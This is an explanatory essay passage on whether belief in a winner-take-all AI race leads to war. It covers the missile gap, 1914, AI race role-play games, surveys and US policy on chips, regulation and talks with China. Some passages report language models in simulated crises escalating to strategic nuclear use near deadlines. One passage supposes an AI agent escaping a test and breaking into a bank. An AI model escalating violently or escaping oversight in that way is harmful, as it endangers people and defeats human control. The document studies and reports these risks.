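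They did believe it, though they disagreed about the numbers. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), prepared for a senior intelligence official, gives each agency's 1960 forecasts. The later figures come from a joint estimate of September 1961, now declassified as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

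| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Historians now usually estimate that the Soviet Union had between four and six ICBMs in 1961. Its first ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and concentrate on a better model. Most of Khrushchev's strength lay in 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States.

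Self-interest may explain why the agencies disagreed, but it doesn't explain why all their figures were too high. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and produced the highest figures every time. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had every reason to guess low, yet even their figure was about ten times too high. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over China to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

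Better evidence existed for some time before it changed the official view. In April 1960 an interagency working group reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, although the official estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960. A September 1961 memorandum published by the State Department still described estimates ranging from "a few" to 125. New intelligence, including photographs from the first spy satellites, then settled most of the argument.

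John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, the so-called missile gap. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no such gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy sped up the building of missile submarines and asked for double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile. In October his administration announced that the United States was far ahead, but the country kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

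McNamara said that year that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He was in a good position to know, but he also had an interest in blaming the information, since he had known for six years that the gap was imaginary. Dwight Eisenhower, who doubted the gap while he was president, had ordered both weapons. The Soviet force also grew eventually, and a later estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964. With accurate beliefs, the United States would probably still have built hundreds of missiles, but fewer of them or more slowly. As with the Manhattan Project, the fear did more to start the programme than to keep it going.

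The episode may also have helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send some of his shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach Washington. Historians usually say he mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to make up quickly for the shortage of missiles at home. If the second motive was important, his boasts had contributed to his problem. They had encouraged an American build-up, and the announcement of October 1961 had then exposed his weakness to the world. But the Americans wanted missiles in any case, and after the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs he would have worried about Cuba even without the boasts.

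The missile gap is relevant to claims about how far a rival has progressed in AI, such as Alexandr Wang's claim that China was outspending the United States or the USCC's "neck-and-neck" claim. It also shows the risk for a country that is behind and pretends otherwise. Putin's talk of a Russian "global advantage" in AI is such a boast, though probably too implausible to frighten anyone. Americans would be more likely to believe a Chinese company that exaggerated its progress to please investors or officials.

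### Belief in attack before 1914

Before the First World War, European generals and politicians widely believed that the attacker would have the advantage. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* that this belief was one of the main causes of the war.

Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, tried to prove with arithmetic that greater firepower favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone fired ten times a minute, the advantage would grow to 10,000. Foch left out that the defenders could shoot from a trench while the attackers had to cross open ground.

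Where attack is easy, a country can feel safe only if it expands, and any delay in a crisis is dangerous. In July 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Germany planned to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège at the start of mobilisation, so it could not mobilise its army without beginning a war. German leaders never made this clear to other governments. British ministers therefore spent the crisis on peace proposals that assumed the armies could mobilise and then stop.

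Some Germans described the stakes in winner-take-all terms. One nationalist writer predicted that Germany would be "a world power or nothing", and another that it would rule the world or disappear from the map. Officials were sometimes calmer in private. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the Foreign Office, admitted in 1910 that if Germany did not start a war, nobody else would. But much of the public believed that Germany was in danger, and Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg complained that extreme nationalists would eventually make any reasonable policy impossible. Leaders can be constrained by a threat they do not fully believe in, much as audience costs constrain a president in the racing game.

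Van Evera also describes what might have happened if Europe's leaders had understood how strong defence was. Germany could have let the Russian army grow, confident of holding it off. Armies could have mobilised and stayed in their own trenches. The quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would very likely have stayed small and soon been forgotten.

Jack Snyder, the other main proponent of this explanation, put more blame on the armies as organisations. According to the bookseller Akademika's summary of his 1984 book, military planners' biases encouraged offensive plans even when the motive was self-defence. This would explain how the belief survived the wars in South Africa and Manchuria, where European observers had seen what modern firepower could do.

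Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, rejects most of this account. He argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, and knew that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. On this view, they did not misjudge modern weapons or attack for fear that their enemies would move first, so better information would not have stopped them. Snyder published a reply the following year.

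Later research supports Lieber's account of what the generals expected. David Morgan-Owen's *Imagined War* (2025), an entry in the war encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, finds no consensus on any side that the war would be short. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, decided not to invade the Netherlands because Germany might need to import goods through it during a long war. In August 1914 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, wanted new warships that could not enter service until mid-1915.

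But the generals could expect a long war and still favour attack. Oliver Stein's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, in 1914-1918-online, reports that although German officers disagreed about how long the war would last, they agreed that they needed a powerful offensive. According to *The Great War*, in The National Interest, the professionals knew how strong defence had become but thought that almost nobody could win a long war, so they had to try to win a short one. That reasoning makes them less foolish than they are in Van Evera's account, but almost as dangerous.

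The German General Staff also believed that time was running out. It calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be too strong for Germany to have any prospect of victory. In December 1912, Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". Russia was in fact gaining power, and an essay on the Cambridge Blog calls its growing military strength the most fundamental change in the European system in the decade before the war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg finds numerous parallels to this thinking among Russian and French leaders, according to H-Diplo/ISSF (2017).

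Germany could lose the ability to defeat Russia without Russia gaining the ability to conquer Germany, and the Germans probably overlooked this. If German leaders mainly wanted security, seeing it might have persuaded them to wait. But if they wanted to dominate Europe, as Lieber thinks, it would have made no difference, because their chance of doing so was disappearing.

Leaders could make the same mistake about AI. A government that expects never to catch up may believe, as Moltke did, that its chance to act is running out, and take preventive action sooner. If it wanted only security, Fearon's argument that hidden nuclear forces would survive could restrain it, as an accurate view of trench warfare could have restrained Germany. The argument would do little to restrain a government that wanted AI in order to dominate others.

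### Limits of the comparison

Historians study these rivalries because something went badly wrong, or nearly did. Few people write books about fears that a government investigated and found baseless. The cases can therefore show that mistaken beliefs sometimes do great harm, but not how often they do. A different selection of cases would suggest the opposite lesson, that complacency is dangerous. In the 1930s, for example, Britain was slow to rearm against a German threat that was real.

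The First World War has a further weakness as evidence. Theorists developed much of their thinking about the security dilemma with this war in mind, so we would expect the theory to fit it. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn that testing a theory on a case that helped inspire it can be a serious problem. The missile gap is a somewhat fairer test, because the declassified estimates record what officials believed before they knew whether the gap was real.

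Leaders also had several motives, and nobody can test whether better-informed generals would have avoided war in 1914. Snyder has since given more weight to other causes. SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I* summarises a 2014 article in which he explains why every great power thought 1914 was a good year for war, citing anxieties about allies and domestic politics. A mistaken belief about weapons may have been necessary for the war but far from sufficient.

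The largest difference from AI is that missiles can be counted. A launch site is big, stays in one place and looks much like the test range, so a few months of good photographs could correct an error that had lasted for years. Satellites can also find a data centre, but they can't show what the models inside it can do. Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, unscientific and often inaccurate. Released models are easier to assess than Soviet missiles were in 1960, because anyone can test them, but secret models are the most likely to frighten a rival.

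Even when weapons can be counted, officials may still disagree about how many there are. In September 1961 the head of Air Force intelligence had access to the same evidence as his colleagues but believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers, two to five times as many as his colleagues believed. Officials who had to judge a secret AI system from its electricity use and a few intercepted messages could much more easily believe what they already feared.

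## What games, simulations and surveys have found

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of superintelligence, but researchers can ask people to act out the decision. The best-documented attempt is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), three facilitators look back on the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024 and report that the side about to lose often attacked.

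### How Intelligence Rising works

Four teams usually play the American government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it is free to invent, and decides what its AI researchers will work on. The teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice, and keeps track of each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

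Research in the game moves up a "technology tree" with four levels. The top level is "radically transformative AI", defined as either an AGI that pursues goals or a very broad set of AI services. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If any team's system is unsafe, the story ends badly.

The facilitators ran five of the games at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. They ran the other 38 for existing groups, including students, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The choices they made as Chinese leaders are therefore better evidence of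 how Western AI specialists expect China's government to act than of how it would act.

### Attacks by the losing side

In "quite a few games", the runner-up, usually a government working with a domestic company, attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. Some attacks were cyber operations to halt or steal the leader's research, others were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Fear of permanent foreign dominance sometimes led a trailing state to start a conflict even when the leader had taken great care over safety.

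Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games they mean by "quite a few". The facilitators filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. They each listed what they remembered, then combined their lists in a session led by a co-author who had not run any of the games. The forms asked about military actions and threats, so the team could count the attacks in those 17 games.

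Others have repeated the finding in stronger terms. Katzke and Futerman write that runners-up in the game "regularly" engage in "direct military conflict", but the facilitators' example of such an attack is a cyber operation.

In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, though the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. The best outcomes came when players saw the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections.

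The facilitators became much more worried about war as they ran more games. They now think a treaty protecting the loser's independence is often necessary for a good outcome. But they also ask what would stop the winner from breaking it, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes.

### Whether the rules created the prize

Most of the game's rules suggest a winner-take-all prize. Formal victory conditions reward teams for accumulating power, and the facilitators call the game "implicitly zero sum". They say that if one country wins, its AI spreads that country's values. The game normally ends when a team reaches the top of the technology tree, so a team in second place has no later turns in which to catch up or copy the leader's work. It also can't lose anything real by starting a war.

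Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, a pattern the facilitators call "winners take all rather than winner takes all".

The attacks are therefore evidence of what people may do when they believe a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, not evidence that it would. Even this evidence is limited. Every group played for much the same prize, so there is no comparison group to show whether players attacked because of the prize, because it was the last turn, or because an attack made a better story.

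The design of earlier versions gives more reasons for caution. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) explain in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that they made AI talent scarce partly to create "adversarial tension" that would push players to be creative. In the free-form version, they also suggested that about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening.

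Role-play has had some success as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Those researchers could check the predictions against what had happened, which is not yet possible for a race to superintelligence.

The facilitators' advice to decision-makers also includes Putin's remark about ruling the world. They write that, given the "perceived stakes", it is hard to see how anyone could rule out extreme measures. This is a reasonable worry about how beliefs could affect behaviour. But the designers had built much of Putin's claim into the rules, and a reader could easily mistake the 43 games for evidence that supports it.

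A better test would compare a version of the game in which the first team to reach the top wins for good with one in which its advantage fades after two turns and play continues. If the trailing side attacked in half of the games with the permanent prize and a fifth of the others, researchers would need about 40 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is about 80 in total, nearly twice as many as the facilitators ran in four years.

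### Crises played by language models

Language models can play far more games than people can, at little cost. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The stakes in the seven scenarios ranged from an alliance's credibility to a regime's survival, but none of the games was about an AI race.

Deadlines had a large effect. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of its games with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. It was fairly passive when there was no deadline, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. No model chose to give in or withdraw.

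This is relevant to winner-take-all claims because they imply that a country must act before its rival finishes or lose its chance. Moltke similarly believed that Germany had only until 1917 to act. But the percentages come from only 12 games per model against the other models, and the scenarios differed in more than their stakes and time limits.

Games played by language models are poor evidence about human leaders. Payne cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and were easily swayed by how the scenario was described. Models have also learned from much writing about nuclear strategy, so they may be repeating theories about leaders. The games are more useful for choosing which changes to a scenario to test on people.

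### What national security practitioners expect

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the American government, with a median of ten years' service. Fifty-four percent of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

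About 63 percent of the practitioners expected systems like AGI by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. They expected systems like superintelligence about five years later. Rendall and colleagues had suggested that policymakers might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. If presidents and cabinets come to share the practitioners' views, such disbelief will do less to prevent such a war.

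The practitioners differ from typical officials, however, in that more than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey also had more than 70 questions about AI, and people who think AI is overrated are less likely to complete it. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

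The respondents' fear of escalation did not make them want to race. They preferred a balance between speed and safety that leaned towards caution, and would not have prioritised general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Anyone who thinks loss of control is that likely has good reason to doubt that a country would gain anything by finishing first.

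### Whether the public accepts the race narrative

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half think this is very important. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent said American leadership was extremely or very important, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. Some 54 percent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

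In the same survey, 36 percent thought that China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 18 percent thought they were about equal. Most of the rest were unsure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in a poll of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy Public First, clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries also thought China was ahead. People who believed that the leader takes everything would presumably find this frightening. But Americans give only modest importance to leading, which suggests that many of them see the race as something like a sporting or commercial contest, which a country can lose and then carry on.

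RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". RAND's answer to whether the public sees AI as a field that America must win was "a resounding yes". But only 37 percent chose 10. RAND's majority of 72 percent includes everyone who chose 6 or more, and a 6 is weak evidence that someone thinks America must win. Even a person who chose 10 might think that coming second would be harmful but tolerable.

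RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about the United States leading in AI, but were no more worried about China leading. This suggests that fear of a Chinese lead comes mainly from people's views of China. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, that fear would count as enmity.

Questions that force a choice are more revealing, because respondents can otherwise say they want to lead without giving anything up. In April 2026, most voters said they preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll that also found more support for guardrails than for leading China in technology. An artists' campaign that wants copyright protection from AI companies paid for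 that poll, so the wording of its questions is more suspect.

Many Americans are also uneasy about AI in general. When Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, 70 percent thought that AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43 percent expected the change to be negative and 25 percent positive. But people who worry about AI because of jobs, electricity bills or superintelligence may or may not think that one country will end up dominating the rest. To measure belief in a single winner, pollsters would have to ask what respondents expect to happen to the country that comes second, and for how long.

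### What happens when researchers mention a rival

Americans become more willing to build AI weapons when they hear that someone else is building them. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025, and 39 percent supported developing such weapons. If another country was developing them, support rose to 53 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Strong support roughly doubled, to 25 percent. The racing game predicts the same reaction. But Gallup appears to have asked the same people both questions, and some may have changed their answer because the second question seemed to call for it. The questions also didn't specify how much the winner would gain.

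The most relevant randomised experiment is several years old. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, researchers divided respondents at random into four groups of about 500. One group was a control. Each of the others read a short news article with a different message:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
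- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then gave their opinion of two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

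Only the message with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI. Respondents rated how far they agreed, so this does not mean that 27 percent of them went from agreeing to disagreeing. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, which is some evidence against the idea that a few patriotic sentences can persuade the public to support a race. But many respondents may have agreed with the call already, and groups of 500 are too small to show a slight change reliably.

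The effect of Musk's message could also be due to chance. The study tested three messages on two policies, which gave it six chances of finding an effect. If none of the messages had any effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would still cross the usual threshold for statistical significance about 26 percent of the time. Oddly, Hawking's message gave a similar warning of war but did not have a similar effect.

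The larger problem is that all four groups, including the control, learned before the experiment began that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. The experiment could therefore measure only what an extra message adds to the race narrative, not the effect of the narrative itself.

Most respondents saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Their answers about the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean everyone who favoured one opposed the other. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among those who read Musk's warning, so even they mostly treated the policies as separate.

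A much smaller experiment tested directly whether talk of an AI conflict is self-fulfilling. The post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a test on 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong. About half first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The group that imagined the scenario gave higher estimates, the opposite of what the self-fulfilling argument predicts. But with about 21 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only a very large effect, and it measured what people expected, not what they wanted their government to do.

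Larger surveys have asked about related subjects without varying the race narrative. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Support for military AI was higher among people who thought AI beneficial and among those who favoured using force in foreign policy. Unexpectedly, it was also higher among people who thought AI risky. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, warnings about AI's dangers could increase support for an arms build-up, although a correlation can't establish that they do.

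### The missing experiment

Few experiments have varied the race narrative, and none of those described here varied how much the winner would gain. A suitable experiment would tell all participants the same story, in which a rival country is six months ahead in AI, and vary only how much they believe the winner would gain.

| Group | What the government's advisers expect | What the rival's leaders expect |
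|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lead will fade within two years | The lead will fade within two years |
| 2 | The leader will dominate for good | The lead will fade within two years |
| 3 | The lead will fade within two years | The leader will dominate for good |
| 4 | The leader will dominate for good | The leader will dominate for good |
| 5 | No information | No information |

Respondents would then say whether they supported a safety rule that delayed new models, more military spending, a treaty with inspections, a cyberattack on the rival's data centres, or an air strike. Comparing the first two groups' answers would show the effect of believing in the prize, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of beliefs about what others believe. The answers about attacks would show whether people who think the stakes are higher are more willing to support preventive action.

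To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of five groups, or 8,000 in all. That is fewer than Jungherr and colleagues surveyed. Officials are much harder to recruit. If researchers split 111 practitioners into two groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

Researchers could learn more from a small sample of officials by showing each one several scenarios. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on regulation. People in seven countries, including China, compared pairs of proposals that differed in their aims, who would enforce them, and whether they were national or international. A version about the prize for winning the AI race might also be possible in China, though respondents there may be reluctant to tell a pollster that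 they disagree with their government about a rival.

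## What governments did after the rhetoric

A government that believed the strongest winner-take-all claims would treat AI roughly as the United States treated the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It would keep advanced chips from its rival, however much its own companies lost in sales. It would take over the leading laboratories, or guard them like weapons factories. It would accept large risks to finish first, since it would consider few accidents worse than losing. It would consider preventive action if the rival seemed about to win.

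Each of these choices requires a government to give something up, so it is better evidence of belief than a slogan. Neither Washington nor Beijing has made them consistently since 2018, and neither has taken over its leading AI companies. China has also made no concerted effort to centralise its computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state programme to build AGI.

### Chips withheld and chips sold

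In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This policy best fits the belief that whoever wins the AI race takes everything. Transformer attributes the restrictions partly to the belief that AGI would bring irreversible dominance, but officials adopted that belief mainly after ChatGPT came out a month later. The belief may therefore better explain why they kept the restrictions than why they introduced them.

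The controls also had a large gap. They covered chip shipments but not remote access, so Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department closed this gap only in November 2026, more than four years later. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centres abroad must now identify the users they serve in countries such as China and Russia. Sellers need additional licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the risk of diversion is high. The long delay suggests that the government was not convinced that everything depended on chips.

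Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the November rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Congress had also been pressing for tougher controls, and the House had passed a bill on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It also repeats that the United States wants the whole world to adopt American technology.

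Trump, meanwhile, let China buy good American chips, though not the best. His administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip in July 2025, and in December he permitted sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent fee. Charging a fee makes sense if chips are valuable goods, but not if selling them could make the United States lose a contest that decides its survival.

The administration had a strategic argument for selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", Fortune (2025) reports. Fortune describes the choice as a dilemma. Tight controls might slow China for a few years but push it to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Sales would keep American companies in the market but might not stop China from investing in alternatives.

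Whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China or withhold them depends on how long the race will last. If the winner will emerge within a few years, China's chip industry in 2040 hardly matters, and the United States should withhold everything now. Selling makes more sense if the contest will last for decades. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales is some evidence that he did not expect a decisive finish soon, although he may not have worked out what his slogan implied.

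### The race as an argument against rules

The race narrative appears most often in arguments about domestic regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that developing AI a month faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri asks whether a country that drops its safety rules gets the security it was promised, and leaves aside whether the race is real.

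Abiri says no, partly because leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good reply to someone who expects deregulation to bring permanent superiority, but not to Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink when both systems approach the top score on a test.

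Abiri also argues that well-designed rules cost less than their opponents claim and can even encourage innovation. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. But AI companies may differ from carmakers, and a long wait for government testing does delay a product, even if it doesn't delay the company's own research.

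Abiri's most persuasive argument is that deregulation endangers the country that deregulates. The first dangers are cyberattacks and mass disinformation, followed by easier access to biological weapons and eventually AGI that nobody controls. Rivals can deregulate too, so each country's attempt to get ahead leaves them all less safe. This could be true even if the race is real and deregulation speeds up American companies.

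It is harder to show that the race narrative caused the deregulation. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, and he did so on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Competition with China was a justification offered after the decision, when David Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies".

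The argument was also not enough to enact the most ambitious proposal it was used to support, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. In December Trump instead signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force on state AI laws, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

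### The order that Trump postponed

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off a signing ceremony for an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before it was due to start. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead.

The order would have done little to slow anyone down. Most of the leaked draft concerned the government's own computer defences, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). One section would have set up a voluntary process for developers to give officials early access to their most capable models, so that people could find and repair vulnerabilities before release. The draft explicitly ruled out any compulsory licence.

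Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, telephoned Trump that morning. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks worried that voluntary testing would turn into licensing, slow American releases and give China the lead, and that a future administration could easily make the testing compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, had both indicated that they supported the order.

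Two other explanations for the postponement don't fit what followed very well. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", but he signed a similar order on June 2, 12 days later, which someone who opposed all regulation would not have done. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) mentions that several chief executives could not attend, but a scheduling problem would not have required a new text.

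*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes in the signed order. The order gave the Commerce Secretary a role, and it cut the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

This is unusually good evidence that the race narrative can affect policy, because a draft from before the calls can be compared with the text signed after them. But a 12-day delay and a 60-day reduction in the access period are modest effects. Trump may also have had several reasons and mentioned the one that sounded best.

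The narrative evidently did not need public support to have this effect. People who telephoned Trump changed his mind, even though Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing that week. A Future of Life Institute poll published the day after the postponement found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, although the exact figure calls for caution because the institute campaigns for such measures.

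### Holding back American models

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public use. The models did not return until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners from June 26 until about July 8, when the administration approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme had become voluntary "in name only".

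The Trump administration held back leading American models for between 12 and 19 days, only weeks after Trump had postponed a milder measure because of China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. In August, after these delays, Zuckerberg warned that a delay of even a month could endanger American leadership.

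However, a government that believed the AI race was winner-take-all might have imposed the same restrictions. If it regarded AI as a decisive weapon, it would want to keep the best models at home, just as the United States would not have sold atomic bombs to the public in 1945. But the restrictions do contradict Sacks's idea of winning through sales.

The government may also have had motives other than the race. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, so officials had an immediate reason to fear its misuse. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, points out that his administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, and suspects the administration of using its powers to punish opponents. The government finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it, which makes these motives hard to tell apart.

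Policy remained unsettled through the summer. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that plans for a public-private body to supervise releases had stalled by late August. The White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other companies. In September Trump rejected the executives' call for a slowdown. Garekar judged that Congress was too divided to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

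### Agreements with China

Talk of a race did not stop the United States and China from negotiating about AI, though their first formal talks, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted American chip controls lifted. Those controls had become an obstacle to discussing safety.

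By May 2026 Singer thought the prospects had improved, because Chinese researchers had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for these risks, and one of Anthropic's founders considered the results similar to his company's. Singer still opposed relaxing the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety.

During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both for the Chinese side. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

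Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might regard that as an incident, an accident or an attack. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set limits on the talks, saying they could not be allowed to drift towards "global governance".

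Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke of "major" military actions, which leaves open whether the agreement covers smaller ones, and did not mention inspections. The Chinese state news agency's account mentioned only safety risks and human control in general.

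These agreements do not show that either government has rejected the winner-take-all claim, because a government can promise to keep people in charge of its weapons while building better AI as fast as it can. Bessent insisted that the promise had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Washington and Moscow similarly set up a hotline in 1963, in the middle of an arms race, because each feared what the other might do.

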